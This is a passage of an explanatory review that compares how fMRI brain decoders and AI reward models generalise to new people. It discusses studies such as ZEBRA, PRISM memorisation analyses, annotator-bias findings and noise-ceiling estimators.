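Jalouzot and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Kong's result, since their speech decoders did not improve when they added people. They trained a decoder on each of the 255 possible combinations of their eight participants. For each person and group size, they reported the best score from any combination that included that person. This should favour larger groups, because only one decoder is trained on a given person alone, while each person belongs to 35 different groups of four, and the best of 35 scores will tend to be higher by luck alone. Even so, the gains were marginal with small networks, and with large networks some people did worse than with a decoder trained only on their own data.

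But everyone in that test was also in the training data, and the first layer of each decoder had separate weights for each person. Jalouzot and colleagues asked whether other people's scans help decode someone who already has hours of scans, whereas Kong and colleagues asked whether other people's scans can replace those hours.

A decoder has to rely on other people's data when it has none from the person being tested, but both studies found that those data help little when it already has plenty from that person. Kong's scores for people in the training data stayed between 79% and 84% whether that data came from one person or 167. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, training on six people instead of one raised the scores slightly with whole-brain scans, from 46% to 49% for one participant and from 29% to 35% for another. With only the visual voxels, it lowered the scores by one to three points.

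Jalouzot's test on new stimuli was also stricter than Kong's, because the test stories were absent from training. Jalouzot and colleagues also tested whether it matters that people hear the same stories. Using about four and a half hours of data from each of the three participants with the most data, they varied the share of training stories that the three had in common from none to all. Accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the main obstacle is variation between people, and suggest that training on several people may start to help with hundreds of participants or with better ways of modelling how people differ.

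### Decoders designed for new people

Two more recent systems try to reconstruct the image that a new person saw, which is harder than choosing it from a list. Both have components designed to separate information about the image from information about the person.

*ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits the features of each scan into two parts that add up to the whole. One part is meant to hold what all brains share, and the other what is specific to the individual. During training, a second network is trained to identify the person from the shared part, while the decoder is trained to adjust that part so that the person can't be identified. A similar adversarial process is used to remove information about the image from the individual part. The system must also be able to rebuild the original scan from its features, which prevents it from removing identity by discarding all the information.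 For a new person, it uses only the shared part.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on seven people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested it on the eighth, using 982 images that were not in the training data. They repeated this with four different people as the test subject.

They judged the reconstructions partly with a two-way test. A program compares the reconstruction with the true image and with some other image, using CLIP features, and checks which is closer. Guessing gives 50%. The table also shows structural similarity, a measure of how well the images match in things like local brightness and contrast. MindTuner, MindBridge and NeuroPictor are earlier decoders that Wang and colleagues used for comparison:

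| Decoder | Data from the test subject | Two-way test | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindTuner | 40 hours | 93.8% | 0.421 |
| MindBridge | 40 hours | 94.7% | 0.263 |
| MindTuner | 1 hour | 83.5% | 0.420 |
| ZEBRA | None | 71.5% | 0.375 |
| NeuroPictor | None | 66.0% | 0.297 |

Wang and colleagues write that ZEBRA is comparable to fully fitted decoders on several measures, and their main example is structural similarity. That measure can't show that a decoder has caught up, because it barely responds to whether the picture shows the right thing. MindTuner's structural similarity is practically the same with one hour of data as with 40, and MindBridge has the lowest structural similarity in the table but the best score on the two-way test. On the two-way test, ZEBRA scores about half as far above chance as MindTuner does with 40 hours, and a single hour of the new person's data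 adds another 12 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system falls short on the meaning of the images, especially with rare kinds of object.

Decoders also score higher when they choose between two images than when they choose from a longer list. If the similarity scores of right and wrong images follow bell curves with the same spread, a decoder that scores 71.5% with two candidates would pick the right image out of 300 only about 2.5% of the time. That is close to the 1% that Kong and colleagues got with new people from the same dataset. By the same conversion, their 45% on the film frames would correspond to about 95% on a two-way test. The conversion is rough, and choosing an image is easier than drawing one, but you would expect a difference this large if the film test were much easier than the test with new photographs.

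ZEBRA also did better with more training subjects. On one new participant, its two-way score rose from 63.7% with four training subjects to 72.3% with seven. A system trained on all seven without ZEBRA's special components scored 63.2%. For this participant, those components raised the score about as much as adding three training subjects did.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pictorial Cortex*, combined four datasets covering 219 people, 177 of whom were the film-watchers Kong used. They first trained a network to compress and rebuild scans of more than 40,000 people at rest, so that it would learn what brain activity generally looks like. They then trained a second network, given codes for the person and the dataset, to split each compressed scan into a part for the image and a part for passing noise.

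To make the division work, the system takes two scans recorded for the same image, often from different people, and swaps their image parts. It should still rebuild both scans, since the image was the same. A new person has no code, so the system starts with a neutral one. It then generates a version of the new scan as if it came from each training subject, extracts the image part from each version, and averages the results.

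The datasets gave quite different scores on the two-way test with CLIP features:

| Dataset | New people tested | Two-way test |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 1 | 77.5% |
| Human Connectome Project films | 10 | 77.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 1 | 68.3% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 1 | 61.8% |

Three of these scores come from a single new person, so they mostly show how readable that person's scans are. The score for the films uses Kong's split and has the same weakness. The best comparison with ZEBRA is the new person from the Natural Scenes Dataset, because both teams held out the same participant. Huo and colleagues scored 77.5% on that person, and Wang and colleagues scored 72.3%. Huo's team also had extra scan sessions from that dataset, so their higher score may not be due entirely to the system's design.

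Some photographs in BOLD5000 also appear among the test images of the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers moved all of these into the test set so that the decoder would not train on images used to test it. Developers who combine several preference datasets face the same leakage problem when a prompt appears in more than one.

Huo and colleagues also retrained three older decoders, including NeuroPictor, on the combined data. Their average scores on new people ranged from 56.5% to 60.6%. Two of the three were built with separate input layers for each person, so they were not designed for this test. The results still show that pooling many people's scans in a common format isn't enough by itself to make a decoder work well on new people.

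Huo and colleagues, unlike Kong, found that the benefit of adding people levels off. They trained the decoder on five random groups of people at each group size. Performance improved most between 10 and 25 people and flattened between 150 and the full training set of about 200. This may not be a general limit, because about four in five people in the combined data watched films, so enlarging the group mostly adds people who saw the same four films. If 200 people had each looked at thousands of different photographs, the decoder might keep improving for longer as people were added.

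### Why new people are difficult

One reason is that aligning brains by their anatomy does not align their fine patterns of activity. Software can stretch and fold each brain to fit a template so that the large landmarks coincide, but people still differ in which small patches within a matched area respond to what. For example, in one person the left of two neighbouring voxels may respond to faces and the right one to buildings, while in another person it is the other way round. A decoder trained on the first person will then mistake faces seen by the second person for buildings, even if the anatomy matches perfectly. Averaging the two voxels would prevent that mistake, but it would also remove the difference that the decoder relied on.

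Huo and colleagues show how large these differences are by plotting two people's scans so that similar patterns of activity appear close together. The scans clustered by person rather than by image. After their system extracted the image-related part of each scan, the two people's responses to the same image were close together. Functional alignment deals with the problem more directly by matching brains according to their responses, but it needs some data from the new person. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, for example, uses scans of the person watching silent films.

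A harder problem is that the same activity can mean opposite things in different people. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) scanned 50 people who judged whether a cloud of dots contained more red or more blue. Each person did this about 700 times and rated their confidence. The researchers divided the cortex into 200 regions and trained a separate model for each region in each person to predict reaction time from the region's average activity.

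When accuracy was averaged over the whole group, only 12% of regions predicted reaction time. When each person was analysed separately, 90% of regions predicted it in at least one person, after a correction for testing 50 people. A typical region passed that corrected test in only 6.6% of people. In many regions, high activity went with slow responses in some people and fast responses in others.

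These reversals are real, but they affect perhaps one region in six. After correction for the 50 people tested, 16.5% of regions had at least one person whose responses were reliably slower with high activity and at least one whose responses were reliably faster. Chance alone would produce almost none. The figure was also 16.5% in a second experiment, with 36 people and a different task, after a similar correction. Without any correction, the figure in the first experiment was 67%, which is nearly meaningless. With 50 people and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about half of all regions would show a reversal by chance even if brain activity were unrelated to reaction time.

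Poor alignment of fine patterns is an unlikely explanation, because Nakuci and colleagues averaged over whole regions. A region's borders could still fall in slightly different places in different brains, but the researchers cite earlier work in which drawing the borders separately for each person improved predictions only a little. They suggest that people may use different brain circuits to do the same job. Some reversals may instead come from how they processed the scans. They removed the signal common to the whole brain, so a region that becomes only slightly more active can appear to become less active.

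Nakuci and colleagues did not test any model on new people, but a hypothetical example shows how a reversal would affect one. Suppose high activity in a region goes with slower responses in 70% of people and with responses that are faster by the same amount in the other 30%. A simple model fitted to everyone would have a slope of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true size. It would underestimate the effect in the majority and predict the wrong direction for the minority, for whom ignoring the region would work better. Scanning another thousand people would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not improve predictions for the minority.

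A more flexible model could avoid this if it could identify which kind of person its data came from. A brain decoder might be able to, since scans contain plenty of information about whose brain they came from. ZEBRA's approach therefore has a possible drawback, because removing everything specific to the individual may also remove information needed to interpret the rest of the scan. An ordinary reward model lacks such information because its input does not identify the annotator.

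## Reward models tested on new annotators

When annotators write their own prompts, a reward model can overfit to individual annotators even without annotator identifiers, because people return to the same subjects and have recognisable writing styles.

Suppose one annotator mostly asks about gardening, types without capital letters, and nearly always picks the shortest answer. Her comparisons can teach the model to score short answers higher whenever a prompt is about gardening and has no capitals. The model has then learned her preference and when to apply it, even though it has no record of who she is. It will do well on her next question but badly with another gardener who types the same way and likes long answers. In a multi-turn conversation, the input usually includes all of the person's earlier messages, which makes the writer easier to recognise.

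### How much a prompt gives away about its writer

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave an early demonstration that annotators leave such traces in language data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, they took three datasets in which paid workers had written questions or sentences to go with a known answer, and trained the language model BERT to guess from the text alone which worker had written it. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

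Geva and colleagues then tested question-answering models on questions by writers who were absent from the training data. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the questions. They held out five small groups of its less productive writers in turn. Each time, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups of new writers and rose for others.

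New writers may write harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out the most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10–30% of the writer's questions into the training data and removed the same number of other questions. If the questions were only harder, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions should have changed little, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed in MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples and depends less on a few writers. The researchers did not repeat this check for the less productive writers, so difficulty may still explain part of the 23-point drop.

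Chatbot prompts can also identify their writers. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an AI company could work out who wrote anonymised prompts. Tools that rewrite the prompts to disguise their author made a negligible difference to the success rate.

A prompt's topic gives only a weak hint about who wrote it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write prompts and rate responses from 21 language models. They then tested for links between the topics people chose and traits such as age, gender and religion. Of the links tested, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would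 be. A reward model would therefore have to rely mostly on phrasing or narrow interests to single out one person in PRISM.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies overfitting in reward models trained on two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) after finding that 21 leading models mostly gave answers with similar values. Because four ordinary answers to a prompt often left people with little real choice, they asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, and annotators picked the one they liked best.

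Verhoeven and colleagues used a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) had applied to the text that language models learn from. For a preference pair, meaning a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, it is:

memorisation = expected accuracy when the pair is in the training data − expected accuracy when it is not

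Accuracy here is the probability, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. Expected accuracy is this probability averaged over models trained on different parts of the dataset.

Suppose models trained on a certain pair give the annotator's choice an average probability of 95%, and models not trained on it give 40%. The pair's memorisation is 55 points, and the models needed the answer in their training data to get it right. If the second figure were 90%, memorisation would be 5 points, because patterns from other pairs would be nearly enough to predict the choice. A pair with averages of 50% and 45% also has a memorisation of 5 points, although no model learned it well. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed both averages as well as the difference.

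They trained 25 reward models on each dataset and split the data by person. All of a person's comparisons were included in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. A search procedure arranged the groups so that any two people were left out together for at most three models. Every reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion weights.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
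|---|---|---|
| People | 1,400 | 770 |
| Conversations | 8,000 | 17,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Who wrote the responses | 21 models in the first turn, then the person's favourite | One model |
| Accuracy on held-out data | 63% | 69% |

The researchers deliberately made three passes through the training data, although accuracy on held-out data peaked after the first, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. A developer would normally stop earlier, so the study probably overstates how much a typical reward model memorises.

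Their measure is also broader than the cross-person gap. When a pair is absent from the training data, so are the person and everything else that person wrote. The measure therefore corresponds to the imaginary reward model's whole drop from 85% to 62%, and only 13 of those 23 points came from the people. Verhoeven's figures lack the score for familiar people with new prompts, which would separate the two parts.

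### What the models memorised

To find out which pairs the models memorised, the researchers described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added what each dataset recorded about its users and, for PRISM, which model had written each response. A small neural network then learned to predict a pair's memorisation from this information. It explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. The table shows how far each group of features typically moved the prediction, up or down:

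| Features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.45 | Does not vary |
| How strongly people preferred the chosen response | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written the response. The reward models did not receive this information directly, but they could infer it from the different styles of the 21 language models. They gave higher scores to responses from models that annotators generally liked. This shortcut fails when an annotator prefers a response from an unpopular model, and the reward models did badly on such pairs unless they had trained on them.

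This shortcut would raise a reward model's score on PRISM even with new annotators, because the same 21 models wrote the test responses. It is of little use in reinforcement learning, where the responses being compared all come from the system in training. PRISM's later turns are similar, in that both responses come from the same model. The reward models did worse on those pairs, even after training on such pairs.

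The reward models also memorised pairs in which the annotator strongly preferred one response. Accuracy on training pairs rose steadily with the strength of the preference, while accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

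The training method may have produced some of this pattern in PRISM. Participants rated responses on a slider, and the researchers included the difference between the two ratings in the training penalty, so the strength of the preference directly affected what the models learned. They could not do this for Community Alignment, which records only the favourite of four responses, yet the pattern was stronger there. For that dataset, they had to estimate the strength of preference from how often different people chose the same response, and only about 2% of conversations started from a prompt given to several people.

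Other people may also not share a person's strong preferences. Someone may strongly prefer an answer on abortion that half the population would reject. Some of the memorisation of strong preferences in PRISM could therefore be overfitting to individuals. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because a strong preference there means that several people agreed.

A different problem is that the models apply rules about length and compliance too widely. The reward models tended to give higher scores to longer responses and to responses that did what the user asked. In PRISM, length and complexity influenced accuracy more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. A reward model can memorise that the annotator preferred a short answer or a refusal in a pair it trained on, but it applies the general rule to a new pair. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM often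 had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word.

The rule partly reflects what people want. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants rated longer responses somewhat higher and refusals lower. But these and a few other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so a model that relies heavily on them will often be wrong.

### How much of this is about people

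The reward models showed the clearest sign of overfitting to people on Community Alignment. Facts about the user were the second most important group of features there, mainly because the models did much worse on people who had at most completed secondary school when the training data included none of them.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that about nine in ten members of this group had joined the study in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in more people with less education. Almost no other users had joined in that wave. The researchers found no difference between the group and other users in their English or choice of topics, and they conclude that the models memorised a trait tied to how the dataset was put together.

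Because the recruitment wave and the education level overlap almost completely, the data can't show which of them the models picked up. People with less schooling may have different preferences, or something about the second wave may have changed how people answered. Either way, the models learned something about a group of roughly a hundred people, which is different from learning the habits of each one. (Gaps between demographic groups are a subject of their own.)

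The 77 facts about the user in PRISM, including age, religion, employment and how often the person uses language models, had little influence. This is evidence against the idea that reward models mainly memorise what kind of person is asking. It is weaker evidence about whether they memorise individuals, because two people with the same background can have quite different habits, and the network that predicted memorisation did not receive annotator identifiers.

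Memorisation varied much more among one person's pairs than between people. This is a better clue that the models did not memorise a few distinctive annotators and ignore the rest, because those annotators' pairs would then probably stand out together. There could still be a cross-person gap. If accuracy dropped by ten points for everyone absent from the training data, people would differ little from each other, but the gap would be large. Some of the variation within each person is also noise, since each held-out average comes from only five models.

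Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for patterns with a method that doesn't require choosing features in advance. In PRISM, responses on politically charged topics, where the better answer depends on the user's views, tended to fall in the middle on both training and held-out accuracy. Even after three passes through the training data, the models had not simply memorised each person's opinion. The researchers describe these results as tentative.

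These findings show which pairs the models memorised, but they are all associations, because the researchers did not change a feature to see whether memorisation changed with it. A smaller replication on PRISM with a model three times the size gave very similar results, but this is weak evidence about the far larger models that leading developers use.

In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model with seven billion weights was trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. A model with half a billion weights scored about three points lower. If accuracy varies between people by 8 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error of the 64% is about 0.8 points, so the score is fairly precise. However, there is no matching score for new prompts from the training participants, so the 64% could be low because the model overfitted to its annotators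 or because PRISM's preferences are hard to predict in general.

### Tests that vary preferences without holding out people

Two recent benchmarks test whether reward models can handle different preferences, but neither measures a cross-person gap. In the main test of Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, the reward model has to choose the answer that meets a user's criteria, with no information about that user beyond the question.

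The best reward models scored roughly 70–75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model used as a judge, did best, with 72% on arts and entertainment questions and 76% on both lifestyle and society. It had also written the answers. With the user's criteria, it scored 98–99%, so the right answer is clear to a model that has them.

Ma and colleagues attribute the 70–75% accuracy to the overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. In one case, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which a sensible adviser would suggest to anyone. That is probably part of the reason, but the preferred answers were also better in general. Human raters gave them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and gave the others 4.3 to 4.6. Simple classifiers trained on style alone, such as how often an answer uses words like "the" and "of", also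 picked the right answer 61–65% of the time. A reward model could therefore beat guessing by a good margin without capturing personal preferences.

The gap between 75% and 98% doesn't measure overfitting either. A reward model that perfectly captured what people in general prefer would still get some of these questions wrong, because it would lack information about how this user differs from others. Personalised reward models are meant to supply that information.

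*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) removes this problem by putting the preference in the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 cases, each with four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, detailed or technical they are. Each response has its own version of the prompt that makes it the best choice. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote the responses and adapted the prompts, so the benchmark has no annotators to hold out.

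A reward model that always favoured the same style would be right in 50% of pairs and would pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The best scores among 24 models were 70% and 49%. The remaining errors can't be due to missing information about what the user wants, because the prompt states it. They are more like the length rule in Verhoeven's study, where a general preference for certain responses overrides the details of the case.

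Small changes in wording also affected the results. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order each time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a specialised reward model, kept the same order in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four responses at once, did so in only 16%, although the two were almost equally accurate. If a reward model's ranking depends on phrasing, its accuracy may drop with new annotators because they word their requests differently, even if they want the same things.

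| Test | New people? | Comparison with familiar people? |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Yes | Yes, using a random split |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Yes | Only on pairs the models trained on |
| *PEBS* | Yes | No |
| Personalized RewardBench | Yes, with one question each | No |
| RMGAP | No annotators | No |

### Individuals or other features of the data

On this evidence, overfitting to individual annotators is a smaller known problem than overfitting to other features of the dataset. In PRISM, the style of the responding model, the strength of the preference and the length of the response all predicted memorisation much better than anything recorded about the user. RMGAP finds frequent errors where no individual's habits are involved. In Community Alignment, a user trait did matter, but a whole recruitment group shared it.

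The ranking could be different in a dataset with fewer annotators. PRISM has about 40 pairs per person, from around six conversations, so no individual has much influence on the model. Geva found the largest drops in a dataset where a few people had written most of the questions. A developer who pays a few dozen people to write and judge thousands of prompts each is closer to that situation and can expect more overfitting to individuals than Verhoeven and colleagues found.

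A small change to Verhoeven's experiment would measure the cross-person gap directly. Each person is in the training data for 20 of the 25 models. If the researchers also withheld one conversation per person from all 25, they could compare accuracy on that conversation between the 20 models trained on the person's other conversations and the five that weren't. The person, prompt and responses would be the same, so the difference in accuracy would show how much a reward model gains from training on that person's other conversations.

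## Telling overfitting from real differences between people

A cross-person gap shows that a model does worse on new people, but not why. The model may have overfitted to the people it was trained on. The same content may take a different form in each person, as when the same face activates different voxels in two people. Or people may really differ in what the model is meant to predict, as when one annotator prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one.

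The remedies differ too. Training on more people reduces overfitting. When the difference is in form, the model needs a little data from the new person to learn how that person expresses the content. Real disagreement isn't an error, and a model that gives everyone the same answer will be wrong for some people however much data it has.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, describe brain responses with a formula that helps to keep these causes apart. Leaving out a constant, it is:

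signal in voxel v at time t = Σ w(v, k) × φ(k, t) + noise

Each φ is a pattern over time that the stimulus evokes, and w is how strongly this person's voxel v expresses it. Two people can share every φ and still have different weights, which is a difference in form. If a scene frightens only one of them, that person has a φ the other lacks, which is a real difference. A model that fits the noise is overfitting. Annotators can also differ in form, as when two people like an answer equally but one rates it "much better" and the other "slightly better".

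### Personal inputs and personal labels

Which cause matters most depends on where the person enters the model. A brain decoder tries to estimate

P(picture | scan, person)

The scan is personal, but the picture is the same whoever looks at it. A reward model tries to estimate

P(choice | text, person)

where the text is a prompt with two responses. Here the input is the same for everyone and the choice is personal. Nobody disputes which picture was on the screen, so a decoder's errors on new people come from overfitting and from differences in form. A reward model also faces real disagreement. (Some decoders predict what a person felt or chose, in which case both the input and the label are personal.)

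In practice, neither model usually receives the person's identity. Each has to average over the people in its training data, according to how likely each person is to have produced the input:

P(picture | scan) = Σ P(person | scan) × P(picture | scan, person)

P(choice | text) = Σ P(person | text) × P(choice | text, person)

A decoder can tell from a scan whose brain it came from. For a person in the training data, it can therefore put nearly all the weight on that person's own term, so pooling many people barely lowers accuracy. This fits Kong's finding that adding people hardly changed accuracy on those already in the training data. For a new person, none of the terms fits exactly.

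If all annotators judge the same prompts, the text doesn't show who is judging, so the model predicts the pool's average judgment for everyone, including the people it trained on. Disagreement lowers its accuracy on familiar and new annotators alike, so it doesn't produce a cross-person gap by itself. A gap can still arise if the pool is small and its average differs from the population's, but recruiting more annotators shrinks it.

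When the model can recognise annotators, like the gardener in the previous section, by the prompts they write, it predicts the preferences of familiar annotators better than those of new ones. This gap looks like overfitting to noise, but everything the model learned about the familiar people may be true.

The closest brain-scan counterpart of a reward model is an encoding model, which estimates

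P(scan | picture, person)

Here too, people receive the same input but respond differently. Without an input identifying the person, an encoding model can do no better than predict the average response, just as a reward model predicts the average choice. The analogy is imperfect because averaging voxels across people can mix brain areas with different functions, whereas "I prefer A" means the same thing whoever clicks on it.

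### Noise ceilings

Before attributing a low score to a flaw in the model, researchers estimate how high the score could have been. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* defines the noise ceiling as the expected score of the true model, the one that generated the responses. Even that model would not predict the test data perfectly, because it cannot predict noise.

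To estimate the ceiling, researchers show the same stimulus to the same person several times. The part of the response that recurs is signal and the rest is noise. If they average n presentations, the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain is:

ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)

*CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* applies this formula to three presentations of each image. Suppose a voxel's noise variance is four times its signal variance. A perfect model could explain 43% of the variance in the average of three presentations, but only 20% in a single one. A model that explained 15% of the variance in single presentations would look weak, even though it had captured three quarters of the explainable variance.

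Many studies report correlations instead. If two viewings of a film produce responses that correlate at ρ, the highest correlation a model could reach with their average is √(2ρ / (1 + ρ)). For ρ = 0.25, this ceiling is 0.63. *TRIBE* (2025) uses the formula for an encoding model tested on films. Each participant had watched two of the films twice. The model reached 0.54 of the ceiling on average. The paper equates this with 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of 0.54, or about 29%. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often confuse correlations with variance when they use noise ceilings.

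Repeating a stimulus to estimate the ceiling only works if the person responds the same way each time. Maier and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to a stimulus once it has become familiar, and that their state changes between sessions. Both would make the estimated ceiling too low. The problem is worse with stories. According to *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, hearing a story again doesn't engage the same mental processes as hearing it for the first time.

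### Other people as the ceiling

When researchers cannot repeat a stimulus, they compare people with each other. Inter-subject correlation is usually the correlation between one person's response to a stimulus and the average response of the others to the same stimulus. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), a study of people listening to stories, computed this correlation for every voxel in five separate stretches of each recording, then averaged over stretches and participants.

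The correlation between one person's scan and the average of many other people's scans is close to the best score that a model without personal information could reach. Such a model makes the same prediction for everybody, and the best single prediction is roughly the average response. Averaging over many people leaves little noise in the estimate of that response.

A model with weights fitted to that person can do better, because people also respond reliably in ways that others do not. Maier and colleagues show that, as the number of people grows, inter-subject correlation approaches:

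true ceiling × similarity between the person's weights and the average weights

The similarity is 1 if the weights are proportional and lower otherwise. If the true ceiling is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.8, inter-subject correlation will be 0.4. A shared model could then reach 0.4 and a personal one 0.5, and the gap is due to real differences between people, not noise. But researchers can't calculate that gap if each person saw the film only once. Maier and colleagues simulated people watching an episode of *Sherlock* and found that many combinations of noise and individual differences would produce the same estimates.

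Some researchers include the person's own scan in the average. This raises the correlation, but doesn't make it a safe upper limit, since in these simulations it fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people. Others fit a model that predicts one person's voxels from other people's and extrapolate to an infinite number of people. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* uses this method to estimate a ceiling of 0.32 from five participants. Maier and colleagues argue that the extrapolation also tends to underestimate the ceiling, which may be why encoding models often beat such ceilings. They recommend reporting a range, so a raw score of 0.3 against an estimated ceiling of 0.4 would become "between 0.30 and 0.75 of what is possible".

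*Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a between-person and a within-person ceiling for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the average activity of whole brain regions. The between-person ceiling, which correlates a person's responses with the average of the other seven people's, was higher than the within-person ceiling, which correlates the average of two of the person's own viewings with a third. It was higher because averaging over seven people removes more noise than averaging over two viewings, not because other people's brains predict a person's responses better than their own does. Some of the models scored above the within-person ceiling, which is possible because that ceiling is a correlation between two noisy measurements.

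The study also shows that a model can do well on new people without capturing how they differ. Gu and colleagues averaged the predictions of models fitted to seven people to predict the eighth person's responses. This average was about as accurate as a model trained on more than 20,000 of the eighth person's own responses. They then checked whether pairs of people with similar measured responses also had similar predicted responses. The correlation was 0.61 for the individually trained models, but about zero or undefined for the averaged models because they predict nearly the same response for everyone.

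### Asking annotators again

Preferences have equivalents of both ceilings. Asking the same annotator twice corresponds to repeating a stimulus, and agreement between annotators corresponds to inter-subject correlation.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. It would make sense for stronger preferences to be more stable, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of at least 11 points, so it could be chance. The 68% may also be lower than it would be in a forced choice, because a switch to "about the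 same" counted as a change.

Agreement between different people depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80% of 300 response pairs, compared with 60–75% in the studies it cites. For a given pair of responses, people cannot on average agree with others more than with themselves, as long as their repeated answers are independent. The *TaP* figure is higher than the 68% self-agreement above, but the two studies used different people and different questions, so a developer who wants to compare the two kinds of agreement has to measure both on the same response pairs.

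### The limit for a single reward model

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work out how much accuracy a model loses by not knowing who is choosing. Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and let z be the probability that a particular person chooses A. A model that doesn't know the person has to make the same guess for everyone. If it guesses A, it will be right with probability E z, the average of z over the population. If it guesses B, it will be right with probability 1 − E z. The best it can do is:

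max(E z, 1 − E z)

A model that knows the person can guess A when z is above one half and B when it is below. It is then right with probability z or 1 − z, whichever is larger, and its average accuracy is:

E max(z, 1 − z)

Suppose 70% of people choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.1. The overall probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so a reward model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 66% of the time, however much training data it has. A model given each person's group could be right 90% of the time. Disagreement between the groups accounts for the 24-point difference, and people's own inconsistency accounts for the remaining 10 points.

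Barreto and colleagues write that knowing the person always helps, but the two limits on accuracy are equal unless some people lean the opposite way from others. If the 30% chose A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, both limits would be 81%, even though that group would still lean towards A less strongly than everyone else.

The limit also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. In the first example, a model that always guesses A is right 90% of the time for the majority and 10% of the time for the minority. Those scores are the same for familiar and new annotators, so the model's cross-person gap is zero. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that a model works well for everyone.

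The limits help interpret the imaginary reward model from the earlier sections, which scored 75% for familiar annotators on new prompts and 62% for new annotators. Suppose every pair of responses divided people like the first example. If the annotators were representative, a model without clues about the person could not exceed 66% in either test. The 75% would show that the model was recognising familiar annotators and using what it had learned about their preferences, which accounts for 9 points of the 13-point gap between the two scores. The other 4 points are the shortfall from 66% to 62% on new annotators. Some of that may come from applying familiar people's preferences to strangers, and some from ordinary errors unrelated to individuals.

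### Estimating the limit from agreement

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. In the first example, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, but a single model can reach 66%. As with Gu's models, this is because another annotator is a noisier predictor than a model that has learned the average.

If two annotators agree on a fraction a of all response pairs, the limit lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. With 70% agreement, the limit is 82% if every pair divides people to the same degree, and 70% if people are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

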